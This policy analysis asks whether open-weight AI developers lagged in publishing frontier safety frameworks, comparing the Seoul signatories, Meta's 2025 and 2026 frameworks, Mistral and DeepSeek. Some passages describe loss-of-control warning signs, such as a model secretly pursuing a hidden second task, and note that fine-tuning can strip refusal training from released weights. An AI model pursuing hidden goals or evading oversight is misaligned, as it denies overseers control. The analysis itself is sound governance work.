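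Finally, open-weight firms are likely to keep their thresholds vague. If a framework sets its threshold at "significant" help to an attacker without specifying how to measure it, the firm can decide what counts after seeing the test results. Hosted firms have the same temptation, but an open-only firm has more to lose from failing a clear test. However, regulators and customers learn less from a vague promise and may give the firm less credit for it.

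### Firms well behind the leaders

This argument assumes that the open-weight firm has a real chance of crossing a threshold. Many open-weight developers were well behind the leading companies when they first stayed silent, and for such a firm q may be close to zero. If q is 0.05, the expected cost of publishing is 0.05 × 60 = 3, which is less than the hosted firm's cost in the example. The firm should then publish, and if it doesn't, the cost of withholding a model cannot be the reason.

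A developer may see so little benefit in publishing thresholds that even small drawbacks outweigh it. This could be true of a small firm that hosts its own models, as well as an open-weight developer that made no promise in Seoul, faces no legal duty and has customers who never ask about biological weapons. Some developers may also think the danger is too speculative to need a policy. The AI Frontiers commentary argued in August 2025 that even the best models gave malicious users only negligible advantages, and a developer that agreed might see publishing a framework as endorsing a fear it didn't share. Other developers may hardly discuss the subject. ChinaTalk notes that nobody at DeepSeek's four-hour investor meeting discussed the dangers of artificial general intelligence, the human-level AI that the company is trying to develop.

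The objection is strongest for 2023 and 2024. The gap between open-weight and closed models has narrowed since then. Zhang cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group, that open-weight models trail the best closed models by six months to a year. The gap is smaller in some subjects. In OpenAI's August 2025 tests of practical knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological risk, its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below one of the company's frontier closed models, and open-weight models from DeepSeek and the Chinese company Moonshot AI did about as well.

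A framework also covers models that the firm has yet to develop. A company a year behind the leader will cross a fixed threshold about a year later, so its current model can be safely below the threshold while its next one is not. A firm that looks ahead may already see this as a drawback of publishing. It could remove most of that drawback with a relative threshold, which rises each time the leaders release a stronger model. A firm that expects to stay behind can therefore publish with little drawback, which makes it harder to attribute a missing framework to release strategy.

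### Promises that do not bind

A company may also publish a framework that it doesn't intend to follow when compliance becomes burdensome. Publishing would then take either kind of firm little more than the work of writing it. Zhang considers the frameworks' real-world effectiveness largely untested and doubts that anyone can yet tell whether companies will follow them under pressure. Liu (2026) expresses the same reservation, particularly for cases where safety conflicts with commercial interest, in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, a report by the Chinese business outlet Yicai on DeepSeek's new policy. Anthropic revised its policy in a way that shows even a company that takes frameworks seriously can remove a burdensome promise.

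Suppose each firm has only a 30% chance of keeping its promise when doing so is against its interests. The hosted firm's expected cost falls from 6 to 1.8, and the open-only firm's falls from 30 to 9. Both are below 10, so both firms publish. As the chance of compliance approaches zero, so does the difference between their expected costs.

But outsiders may see that the promise is weak and value it less. If they also discount it to 30%, the benefit falls from 10 to 3. The hosted firm still publishes, because 3 is more than 1.8, and the open-only firm still doesn't, because 3 is less than 9. The difference between the firms stops mattering only if outsiders reward publishing more than is justified by how likely they think the promise is to hold. The Seoul commitments partly rewarded publishing in this way, because a signatory could meet the deadline with a document before anyone could know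 whether the company would follow it.

California's law requires the firms it covers to comply with the frameworks they publish. This makes a demanding threshold a greater burden for them than it would be in a voluntary framework, but publishing nothing now has drawbacks too. An open-weight developer covered by the law therefore has good reason to publish a framework and to choose its thresholds carefully.

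Open-weight developers may also find it harder to break a promise unnoticed, because outsiders can repeat the tests on released weights. It is much harder for outsiders to check whether the monitoring of a hosted model works as described. A voluntary framework with clear thresholds could therefore constrain an open-weight developer more than one that only hosts its models, though the open-weight developer could weaken that constraint by making the thresholds vague.

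## Did open-weight developers publish later than closed ones?

By the end of March 2025, seven weeks after the Seoul deadline, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework. Five of the nine that let anyone download their best model had published, compared with seven of the eleven that kept their best model's weights private. If one more open-weight developer had published, that group would have had the higher publication rate.

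The counts depend on how one classifies companies that release some models openly and keep others private. Here a company counts as open-weight if, on 10 February 2025, anyone could download the weights of the most capable language model it had developed itself. Releasing only a smaller model openly isn't enough, because frameworks are about the most capable models. Companies that release their weights under a non-commercial licence still count, because people can copy the weights either way.

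METR maintains the usual list of published frameworks. Longterm Wiki's *METR's Analysis of Frontier AI Safety Cases (FAISC)* preserves a March 2026 copy, which gives dates for the first frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft. "By March 2025" in the table means the framework appears in the comparison METR published that month. METR doesn't record how companies release their models, so the classification is based on each company's models at the time. The last column gives the most recent status supported by evidence.

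| Company | Best own model, February 2025 | Weights | First framework | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Private | September 2023 | Version 3.4 by November 2026 |
| OpenAI | o1 | Private | December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Pro | Private | May 2024 | Version 3, September 2025 |
| Naver | HyperCLOVA X | Private | 2024 | Published |
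| Magic | LTM-2-mini, unreleased | Private | 2024 | Published |
| Amazon | Nova Pro | Private | By March 2025 | Published |
| xAI | Grok 2 | Private | February 2025, as a draft | No longer a draft by December 2025 |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 405B | Downloadable | 3 February 2025 | Published |
| Microsoft | Phi-4 | Downloadable | 8 February 2025 | Published |
| G42 | Jais 70B | Downloadable | February 2025 | Published |
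| Cohere | Command R+ | Downloadable, non-commercial | February 2025 | Published |
| Nvidia | Nemotron-4 340B | Downloadable | By March 2025 | Published |
| IBM | Granite 3.1 | Downloadable | None | Summary of existing governance only |
| Mistral AI | Mistral Large 2 | Downloadable, research use | None | None by December 2025 |
| Technology Innovation Institute | Falcon 3 | Downloadable | None | None by December 2025 |
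| MiniMax | MiniMax-Text-01 | Downloadable | None | None by December 2025 |
| Samsung Electronics | Gauss 2 | Private | None | On-device AI framework only |
| Inflection AI | Inflection 3.0 | Private | None | None by December 2025 |
| Zhipu (now Z.AI) | GLM-4-Plus | Private | 2026, jointly with Concordia AI | Joint document |
| 01.AI | Yi-Lightning | Private | None | None by December 2025 |
| *Did not sign:* DeepSeek | R1 | Downloadable | 3 December 2026 | Published |
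| *Did not sign:* Alibaba | Qwen2.5-Max | Private | None | None by December 2025 |
| *Did not sign:* Moonshot AI | Kimi k1.5 | Private | None | None by December 2025 |

Four of the Chinese companies in the table, Zhipu, 01.AI, Alibaba and Moonshot, are now known for open weights, but each one's best model was still private when the deadline passed in February 2025. All four had released weights for other models or would do so within months. Open release of their best models therefore can't simply explain why they had not published safety frameworks by then.

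A company with a missing entry has no public framework, but it may still have a policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out, for example, that the European Code of Practice requires signatories to supply a framework to the EU's AI Office. A company could do that without putting the document on its website.

Z.AI is the hardest developer to classify in 2026. It wrote a risk management framework for open-weight models with Concordia AI, but in August TNW's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that Z.AI had published no safety framework for its GLM-5.2 model. A general framework written with another organisation may not commit Z.AI to anything for a particular model. DeepSeek is easier to classify because Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* describes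 the company's own policy.

### How much depends on the classification

Several companies could reasonably go in the other group. Google and xAI kept their flagship models private but had released the weights of others, Gemma and Grok-1. Microsoft's best in-house model was downloadable, but the company earns far more from hosting OpenAI's models. Cohere let researchers download Command R+ but charged businesses to use it. IBM is clearly an open-weight developer, but it is uncertain whether its document counts as a framework.

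| Change to the rule | Open-weight companies that published | Other companies that published |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 9 (56%) | 7 of 11 (64%) |
| xAI's draft doesn't count | 5 of 9 (56%) | 6 of 11 (55%) |
| IBM's and Samsung's documents count | 6 of 9 (67%) | 8 of 11 (73%) |
| Only frameworks with capability thresholds count | 3 of 9 (33%) | 6 of 11 (55%) |
| Google and xAI are open-weight | 7 of 11 (64%) | 5 of 9 (56%) |
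| Google, xAI, Zhipu and 01.AI are open-weight | 7 of 13 (54%) | 5 of 7 (71%) |
| Microsoft and Cohere are not open-weight | 3 of 7 (43%) | 9 of 13 (69%) |
| Microsoft and Cohere are not open-weight, Zhipu and 01.AI are | 3 of 9 (33%) | 9 of 11 (82%) |

The last row, which classifies companies by reputation and main business, is probably closest to the common impression that open-weight developers stayed silent. If one drew twelve publishers at random from the twenty signatories, a given group of nine would contain three or fewer of them about 4% of the time. That would be fair evidence for the hypothesis if someone had fixed this classification before looking at who published, but it is much weaker when this is the most favourable of the eight classifications. Under the original rule, a random draw would give the open-weight group five or fewer publishers about 54% of the time.

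The row that counts only frameworks with capability thresholds is more relevant to the argument about cost, which concerns thresholds rather than documents in general. This count removes Nvidia and Cohere from the open-weight group and Naver from the other. The gap widens to 21 percentage points, consistent with the argument, but a random draw would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 31% of the time.

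Adding the three companies that made no promise in Seoul changes little. None of them had a framework in March 2025, so the original counts become five of ten and seven of thirteen.

### The companies that don't fit

Meta fits the hypothesis least well. It was the best-known open-weight developer, and it published a framework with capability thresholds a week before the deadline. Microsoft and G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group that had released the Arabic-English model Jais, also published thresholds in February. However, only two of these three companies count as open-weight under every version of the rule.

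Among the companies with private weights, Inflection AI and 01.AI published no safety framework. Both had largely stopped competing at the frontier by then. Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's staff in March 2024, and 01.AI had given up training the largest models. Samsung, which used its Gauss models internally and in its devices, published a framework for on-device AI, and xAI released a draft framework.

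Publishing a framework on time also didn't guarantee that a developer had met all its commitments. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that tracked the Seoul commitments, found nine days after the deadline that most signatories had not fully met them. Its examples were Mistral, Meta and xAI, which include both open-weight and closed developers.

The dates support the hypothesis better than the counts do. Five companies published frameworks before 2025 (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Naver and Magic), and all five kept the weights of their best model private. Every open-weight developer that published a framework did so in the weeks around the deadline or later. If the twelve companies that published had done so in random order, the chance that the first five would all be companies that kept their best model's weights private would be about 3%.

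But three of those five were the leading developers in the field, and the founders of two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, talked about catastrophic risk long before anyone proposed a framework. They probably would have been early whatever they did with their weights. Naver and Magic are more interesting, because neither led the field. Magic published its policy months before it appeared on the list of Seoul signatories. Two companies are not much evidence, though, and Google would move into the open-weight group if Gemma counted.

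Comparing similar companies gives mixed results. Google and Meta are both large American companies that make most of their money from advertising, and Google published its safety framework about nine months before Meta. Amazon, also a large American company, keeps its weights private but published at about the same time as Meta. Release strategy might explain why Meta was slower than Google, but it doesn't explain why Amazon was about as late as Meta.

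G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute are an even closer match. Both are based in Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates, and both released weights and signed in May 2024. Only G42 published a framework, so the release channel, the country and the date of the promise don't explain the difference.

METR's list had the same twelve companies in December 2025 as in March. The next documents in the table came in 2026 from two open-weight developers, Z.AI and DeepSeek. DeepSeek published its document almost 22 months after the deadline, though it had never agreed to that deadline.

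### Home country, size and distance from the frontier

A company's home country predicts whether it published a framework about as well as any other factor. Nine of the eleven American signatories had one by March 2025, compared with three of the nine from elsewhere. The most favourable classification by release channel produced the same split, but classifying by country requires no judgement about mixed cases.

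Separating the two causes leaves very small groups:

| Home country | Open-weight companies that published | Other companies that published |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 3 of 4 | 6 of 7 |
| Elsewhere | 2 of 5 | 1 of 4 |

Open-weight developers did slightly worse among the American companies and slightly better among the rest. One company's decision could change either comparison.

None of the three Chinese signatories published by the deadline, so comparing them can't establish whether release strategy made a difference. Since then, nearly all of China's leading developers have moved to open weights. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI in 2025, Wrapped* describes almost every notable Chinese model of that year as open source and reports that engineers and executives credited DeepSeek's example. Any difference now between Chinese open-weight developers and American hosted ones could therefore be due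 to country as much as release strategy.

China's AI rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse in cyberattacks or biology, according to Graham Webster, a Stanford researcher cited by TNW. A Chinese company might therefore assign its compliance staff to political content and social stability and have little reason to publish thresholds for catastrophic misuse, whether or not it releases its models' weights.

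Membership of the Frontier Model Forum is another rival explanation. All six companies that were members at the time published a framework, compared with six of the other fourteen signatories. The members included Meta and Microsoft, which both published despite releasing open-weight models. Forum members share drafts, methods and definitions, which makes a framework easier to write. But most are also very large companies with the staff to write one, and companies that already wanted a framework may have been more likely to join.

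A developer's size alone explains less. Magic published early even though it was a small start-up, while IBM and Samsung had the resources they needed but produced narrower documents.

Distance from the frontier is harder to measure and changes over time. Many of the companies without a framework were well behind the leaders in February 2025, but so were Naver, G42 and Cohere, which published. By 2026 the distance had shrunk. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute found open-weight models closing in on private ones in cybersecurity. A company that first publishes in 2026 may be reacting to what its models can now do. It may also have new income from hosting, new customers or a new legal duty, and all of these arrived at about the same time.

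Developers also change how they release models, sometimes within weeks. In autumn 2026 Moonshot put Kimi K3.1 Pro on its API and promised to release the weights by 4 November, as the programmer and AI blogger Willison (2026) noted on launch day. A rule like the one above would have classified Moonshot differently before and after the weights became available. Alibaba has moved in the opposite direction, keeping the weights of its top Qwen models private since late 2025.

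With only twenty companies and at least four overlapping causes, no statistical adjustment can isolate the effect of open release. A large effect would probably still show. If publishing weights made it nearly impossible to produce a framework, we would not expect Meta, G42 and Nvidia to have all published one within a few weeks of the deadline. The record is compatible with a moderate effect or none.

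### What the published frameworks contain

By a rough measure, open-weight developers promise almost as much in their frameworks as other developers do. METR's December 2025 comparison records which of nine components each framework contains, including capability thresholds, security for the weights, conditions for halting and a schedule for testing. The five open-weight developers' frameworks contain an average of 7.2 components, and the other seven developers' frameworks contain an average of 7.6.

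| Company | Weights in February 2025 | Components, out of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | Private | 9 each |
| Meta, Microsoft, G42 | Downloadable | 9 each |
| Amazon | Private | 8 |
| Magic | Private | 7 |
| xAI | Private | 6 |
| Naver | Private | 5 |
| Nvidia | Downloadable | 5 |
| Cohere | Downloadable, non-commercial | 4 |

Three of the open-weight developers' frameworks have every component, and two have about half. Cohere's has the fewest, partly because it has a different purpose. METR notes that it concentrates on risks to Cohere's business customers, such as insecure code and discriminatory outputs. That focus probably has more to do with whom Cohere sells to than with its release of open weights.

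Counting components shows only whether a framework mentions a subject, so a loose rule about halting development counts as much as a precise one. Stelling and colleagues at the risk-management non-profit SaferAI assessed the same twelve companies in more detail, scoring them on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and who is responsible.

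The scores are low. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on each criterion would score 54%. The highest and lowest scores fit the idea that open-weight developers promise less, but they support it only weakly because Cohere came last for the reason given above.

One criterion in Stelling and colleagues' assessment points the other way: whether a company had a dedicated executive in charge of risk. Anthropic scored 75%, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning a related role without describing it in detail. Three of the four companies that scored above zero therefore had a downloadable best model. This is limited evidence, since it comes from a single criterion on which a brief mention earned 25%.

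The argument from cost predicts that open-weight developers keep their thresholds vaguer than others do. Any such difference would be hard to see in the scores, because hosted companies are already so vague. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Even Anthropic, with the highest score, had not solved this by the following summer, when the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urged it to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk.

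Several companies measured their risk relative to that of competitors. The argument from cost implies that open-weight developers would prefer this kind of threshold. Stelling and colleagues warn that such thresholds could let standards slip across the industry.

Stelling and colleagues caution that documented commitments may not match what companies do, and a company with a thin framework may still test its models carefully.

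### Safety results for Chinese models

The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, searching for published safety-test results for specific models. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), 31 releases had such a result, and only nine had it at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all for 813 releases, though the companies may have run tests privately.

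Antipov (2026) reports in *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* that results for another sixteen models appeared after launch, with a median delay of 42 days and a maximum of 349. Few of the results concerned the severe risks that frameworks address. Of the nine documents available at launch, three covered tests for cyberattack or biological capabilities. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, were improving fastest, but 93% of them had no published results, little better than the rest.

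The total alone can't show that open-weight models had fewer results than private ones. The nine companies include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.AI and MiniMax, which have released open-weight models, but also ByteDance, Baidu and Tencent, which have kept important models private. The published figures don't separate downloadable models from hosted ones, and they don't include American or European companies for comparison.

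Even if a quarter of the releases, about 214 models, were available only through hosted access, and all 31 published results were for those models, more than 85% of them would still have had no published result. Unless hosted models were a very small part of the sample, then, Chinese companies published little about those as well, which suggests that something besides open release kept them from publishing more.

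By Antipov's account, GLM-5.3 came closest of any model to being properly tested for dangerous abilities at launch. Z.AI intended to publish the model's weights. The company held them back for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

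## What did Meta and Mistral do with the promise they made in Seoul?

Meta and Mistral signed the Seoul commitments on the same day in May 2024, and both were known for models that anyone could download. Meta published a framework a week before the February 2025 deadline, while METR's comparison still included none from Mistral in December 2025. Open release alone can't explain that difference, because both companies practised it. But it might explain what Meta wrote in its framework, and why Meta rewrote the framework in April 2026, a day before launching a flagship model with private weights.

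### Meta's first framework

Meta (2025) built its Frontier AI Framework, published on 3 February 2025, around six disasters. Three involve computers: a model breaks into a well-defended corporate network without human help, a model finds and exploits serious unknown flaws in popular software before anyone can patch them, and a model automates scams that cause widespread economic damage. The other three are the spread of known chemical and biological weapons to people with little skill, the spread of more destructive biological weapons to skilled groups, and the development of new biological weapons.

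For each disaster, Meta described at least one "threat scenario" (a way someone might cause it) and some of the abilities a model would need to help. Testers first check whether the model has those abilities and, if it does, test whether it could carry out the scenario.

Meta uses the results to assign a model one of three risk levels. A moderate-risk model gives no significant help with any scenario, and Meta may release it. A high-risk model gives significant help but can't carry out a scenario, and Meta keeps it within a core research team unless safeguards bring the risk down to moderate. A model is critical-risk if it would "uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta can't reduce the risk in the planned form of release. Meta then stops development and limits access to a few experts.

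Meta defined "uniquely enable" to mean that the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Suppose a new Llama model could guide a novice through making a known chemical weapon, but another company's downloadable model already could. The attack could happen without Llama, so Llama wouldn't count as critical.

Llama could still be rated high-risk, which would also block its release. But Meta measures how much a model helps users partly through uplift studies, which compare people who have the new model with people who have only existing resources, including existing AI models. If the comparison group used the other company's model, Llama would add little, and Meta could rate it moderate and publish the weights. This is a marginal-risk test, which open-weight developers will prefer if the cost argument is right.

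The Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025), written three days after Meta published the framework, criticized the word "uniquely" as unclear in this situation. It also objected that a model had to have every ability a scenario required, so a model that helped with a single important step would not be covered. Meta's "high" risk level partly answers that objection because it covers models that greatly improve performance on key tasks. But Meta acknowledged that it had no definitive numerical measure of uplift, and it left the final assessment to senior managers.

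### What changed in 2026

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated 7 April 2026, lowers the threshold for calling a model dangerous and weakens the consequences of doing so. Its main test is whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, meaning be a material factor in it.

| Level | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | No significant help; Meta may release | No substantial contribution; Meta may deploy |
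| High | Significant help; Meta does not release unless safeguards reduce the risk to moderate | Deployment could contribute substantially; Meta may deploy once tested safeguards reduce the risk to moderate |
| Critical | Uniquely enables a scenario and Meta can't mitigate the risk; Meta stops development | Further development could contribute substantially, or deployment could uniquely enable a scenario and Meta can't mitigate the risk; Meta may continue only with tested safeguards |

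The change at the high risk level is partly a change in wording, because the 2025 version already let Meta reduce a model's risk to moderate. "Stop development" was a firmer promise than "develop with mitigations", though Meta had always intended to resume development once it found adequate safeguards.

Meta also changed what it compares a model with. Both versions cover only disasters that people can't already cause with existing tools, but the 2026 version specifies existing tools "without access to general-purpose AI". Its hacking scenarios likewise depend on whether an attack becomes much cheaper or faster than it would be without frontier AI. In those scenarios, Meta can therefore no longer excuse its own model by pointing to a competitor's downloadable one. But Meta didn't make the change throughout the document, and in its definition of an uplift study the comparison group still has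 access to existing AI models.

Meta's framework now covers more models. The 2025 version defined frontier AI as models that exceed the most advanced ones, which could exclude any model from a company that was behind its competitors. The 2026 version includes any model trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, and any model likely to be more capable than Meta's existing ones in a dangerous area.

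The rule for hacking is much more definite than anything in the 2025 version. Testers give a model ten attempts at each of several simple "capture the flag" exercises, in which it must break into one weakly defended machine or solve a puzzle to find a hidden piece of text. If the model solves fewer than 75% of the exercises in every category, Meta rates it moderate or lower. If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high-risk and holds back that deployment until Meta has done harder tests.

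The 75% figure is stricter on the developer than it may look, because a model with a 13% chance of solving an exercise in one attempt has about a 75% chance of solving it at least once in ten (1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75). In the harder tests, one success can be enough to make a model high-risk, such as getting through a realistic corporate network without setting off standard alarms, or producing working code that exploits a critical flaw in a popular program. GLM-5.3 might well be high-risk by this standard, given its complete attacks on Chrome.

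Meta now promises to fine-tune a model on the dangerous subject and estimate the most that others could get out of it before releasing the weights or offering customers a fine-tuning service. In 2025 it had promised only to account for the tools and supporting software that an attacker might add. The new promise addresses the gap that Dombrowski and colleagues had found in Meta's testing of Llama.

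The 2026 version also covers loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Meta tracks two ways this could begin. Developers could lose the ability to judge a model's safety before deployment, or to monitor it afterwards. Early warning signs include a model completing software tasks that take a professional two hours or more, and pursuing a hidden second task without spoiling the main one. Meta gives harder tests to a model that shows such signs. Its illustrative limits for such a model include a score of at least 40% on MASK, a test of honesty.

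Meta considers loss of control about equally likely however a model is deployed, even if only its own staff use it. Adding this risk to its safety framework therefore gives Meta little new reason to keep weights private.

### What is a refusal score worth after release?

Meta gives an example pass mark for biological weapons based on BioTIER, a test of whether a model refuses requests for information that could support weapons development. A model above the moderate level must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time when testers use a typical set of attacks. A model could therefore pass while giving unsafe answers to 60% of requests under attack. Meta may set a higher bar where the model's abilities or the form of release increase the risk.

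A hosted service can use filters to help it reach and keep such a score. Refusal training is so cheap to remove that an open-weight model could score 80% on the day of its release and someone else's altered copy could score close to zero soon afterwards.

Meta's general rules for testing safeguards come close to addressing this problem. For open-weight releases, Meta will consider attackers who can change the model's behaviour through further training. If the 40% bar also applies after such training, Meta must fine-tune the model, repeat the BioTIER test and get safe answers at least 40% of the time. Ordinary refusal training would almost certainly fail this test, and Meta would have to withhold the weights of any model that needed it.

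But Meta doesn't say whether its "typical" attacks on BioTIER include fine-tuning. If they consist only of prompts, a model could pass and then lose its refusals to fine-tuning the same week. Meta plans to publish a preparedness report on its testing for each frontier release and promises to list the attacks it used, so readers may be able to tell whether fine-tuning was among them.

Monitoring after release gets less attention. The research aims at the end of the 2025 version included better monitoring of open-source models after release. In the 2026 version, that aim refers to monitoring "models" after deployment and doesn't mention open source. Meta also promises to watch for malicious hacking "across our products", which doesn't cover copies that other people run. If Meta released the weights of a model it had previously only hosted, it would have to publish an updated preparedness report.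 The report would tell the public about the new risk, but it wouldn't let Meta see what people do with their copies.

### Meta closes its best models and reopens an older one

Zuckerberg had become more guarded about open release by July 2025, and Meta changed its practice on 8 April 2026, when it released Muse Spark as a closed model. The model ran in Meta's own apps, and selected partners could use it through a private preview of the API. Fortune (2026) observed that this made Muse Spark more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's competitors. Meta hoped to open later versions. The Next Web (2026) attributed the closure to competition, because an open release would have shown Meta's technical advances to rivals while Meta was trying to catch up.

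Meta partly reversed course on 10 August, when it released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a family of small models that can run on a laptop, and promised those of a much larger model, Muse Spark 1.2. In *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay published the same day, Zuckerberg called a balance of power "the foundation of safety" and argued against leaving advanced AI to a few institutions. Fortune (2026) reported that he also presented American open models as an answer to Chinese ones from DeepSeek and Moonshot. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he said an independent board would approve Meta's safety criteria for releases and review whether they were met. Under Meta's April framework, the chief AI officer or the director of alignment and risk made those decisions.

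Meta kept its best models closed. On 12 October it launched its new flagship, Muse Wonder, through its API and coding tool (Meta, *Muse Wonder*, 2026). Three days later it published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters and can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers. Lambert's *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026) says this model is probably Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training, and places it behind GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, two Chinese models that were already available to download.

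Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) confirms the extra safety training and reports that the model met the company's thresholds for release. Meta now called its policy the "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", so the thresholds may have changed since April. The announcement doesn't give the model's risk level before the extra training, so readers can't tell whether it was high-risk and needed durable refusals to pass, or was already moderate. Meta published a model card with detailed results on the day of release and promised a full evaluation report "soon", which would be after people already had the weights.

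The model card, as Lambert quotes it, recommends that deployers add guardrails suited to their own use. That is sensible advice for a business building a product, but someone who wants a weapon will leave the guardrails out. Meta's licence includes an acceptable use policy, though Lambert expects many users to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only egregious violations.

### Did the closed model bring the fuller framework?

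The timing in April fits the cost argument well. Meta dated its more detailed framework 7 April and launched Muse Spark on 8 April. The changes in substance also fit, because once Meta hosted its best model, it could replace "do not release" with "deploy with mitigations" and accept a lower threshold.

Meta's first framework is harder to reconcile with the argument. Meta published it while Llama was still its flagship, and wrote in it that it intended to keep releasing models openly. The framework already had all nine of METR's components. Open release evidently didn't stop Meta from publishing thresholds, though it may have encouraged Meta to choose ones that its models were unlikely to cross. The 2026 version drops the statement of intent and refers only to sharing weights in a way "consistent with" the framework's processes.

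New law may also explain the rewrite. California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, three months before Meta's second version, and it applies whether or not a developer publishes weights. It defines frontier models by the same figure of 10²⁶ operations. It also requires developers to protect whistleblowers and to send the state summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, and Meta added provisions on both. The wording of Meta's schedule for reviewing its framework closely resembles that of the European Code of Practice, which Meta had refused to sign. Meta cites neither text as a reason for the changes, but the overlap is too specific to be a coincidence.

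Meta had also reorganised its AI work, in what it described in October 2026 as a "ground-up overhaul" that had begun fourteen months earlier. The 2026 framework gives responsibility to a chief AI officer and a director of alignment and risk. New managers with a more capable model might have rewritten the policy whether or not they planned to release the weights. The events of April 2026 are therefore weak evidence for the cost argument, since the law, the management and the release channel all changed within about a year.

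Muse Spark Open is a somewhat better test, because Meta used a framework written for a mostly closed company to approve an open release. Meta chose a model that was behind both its own flagship and the best downloadable Chinese models, so it could keep fairly strict thresholds without giving up open release altogether. Those two goals will conflict more if Meta wants to release the weights of a model as good at hacking as GLM-5.3.

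### Mistral's record

Mistral had published no framework by December 2025, so outsiders couldn't compare its releases with limits it had set in advance. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has long preferred to place responsibility on those who build on or use the models. In November 2023, during negotiations over the EU's AI Act, he argued that lawmakers should regulate products built on AI and leave the underlying models largely alone. Mistral's model cards have reflected the same view. In the card for Mistral Nemo Instruct, an open-weight model from July 2024, the company warned that the model had no moderation mechanisms and invited the community to work on guardrails. Because a framework makes the developer answerable for what its model could do in anyone's hands, a company with this view has little reason to want one.

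That attitude suits a business whose customers run models on their own machines, so open release may partly explain it. But Mistral also says little about models it keeps private. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* gives it zero on all 26 indicators of openness about the training data, computing power and energy use behind Mistral Medium 3, whose weights Mistral has not released. Mistral says it keeps its datasets and training methods proprietary. These indicators don't measure safety, but they suggest a general habit of disclosing little, which open release can't explain.

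Mistral's distance from the frontier probably mattered too. Lambert estimated in October 2026 that, without Muse Spark Open and a new model from the American start-up Reflection, more than twenty Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one. Mistral could reasonably have doubted that any of its models would cross a threshold. But in that case a framework should have done little to restrict its releases, so its continued silence suggests that it saw little benefit in publishing one.

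Mistral announced Mistral Large 4 with benchmark results in mid-October, but Meta released the weights of a stronger model before Mistral's were ready. Later in October, The Next Web reported that Mistral had released the weights and that the model had a trillion parameters. Mistral had at least a short time between announcing the model and giving up control of it to publish thresholds and test results for outsiders to examine.

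### Opposite answers to the European code

In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, while Mistral, which had no public safety framework, agreed to sign it. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, objected that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. Meta had published a framework with thresholds five months earlier, so it can't have refused because it was unwilling to publish any, but it may not have wanted a regulator to judge them.

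Mistral's signature doesn't show much enthusiasm for regulation either. Earlier that month, Mensch had joined other European executives in asking the EU to postpone important parts of the AI Act for two years. A likely motive for signing is that the European Commission offered signatories a simpler way to show they were complying with the Act, which is valuable to a French company that sells to governments and large businesses. That motive is unrelated to how Mistral releases its models.

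Open release wouldn't have exempted either company from the Act's strictest duties. Constantin (2026) points out in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that the Act's exemption for open-source models does not cover frontier models. She was writing on 2 September 2026 about Muse Spark 1.3, and Meta would not say whether it planned to release that model's weights.

The code also makes Mistral's silence harder to interpret. Mistral promised in Seoul to publish a framework, and it may have one that the EU's AI Office has read but the public hasn't.

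## Why did Chinese open-weight developers start to publish in late 2026?

METR's comparison of December 2025 included no Chinese company. In November 2026, Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI published a risk framework for open-weight models in general. On 3 December, DeepSeek published the conditions under which it will release a model's weights. DeepSeek promised to keep releasing weights, so a move away from open release does not explain why it published. Its release strategy may still have shaped the conditions it chose.

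Two years earlier, in December 2024, DeepSeek had joined sixteen other Chinese companies in signing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, a domestic pledge separate from the Seoul commitments. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the two closely resembled each other, including in their promises to test for severe threats and to be more transparent. DeepSeek's long silence afterwards suggests that the pledge put little pressure on it.

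### How DeepSeek's policy works

The public document is a 12-page summary of a policy on four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Harmful manipulation means using persuasion or deception to influence large populations or people who make important decisions. According to the Chinese news portal ifeng, DeepSeek runs separate tests of what a model can do, what it tends to do, and how well the safeguards work. It separates abilities from tendencies because, as Liu explains, a model that can deceive people may not tend to do so.

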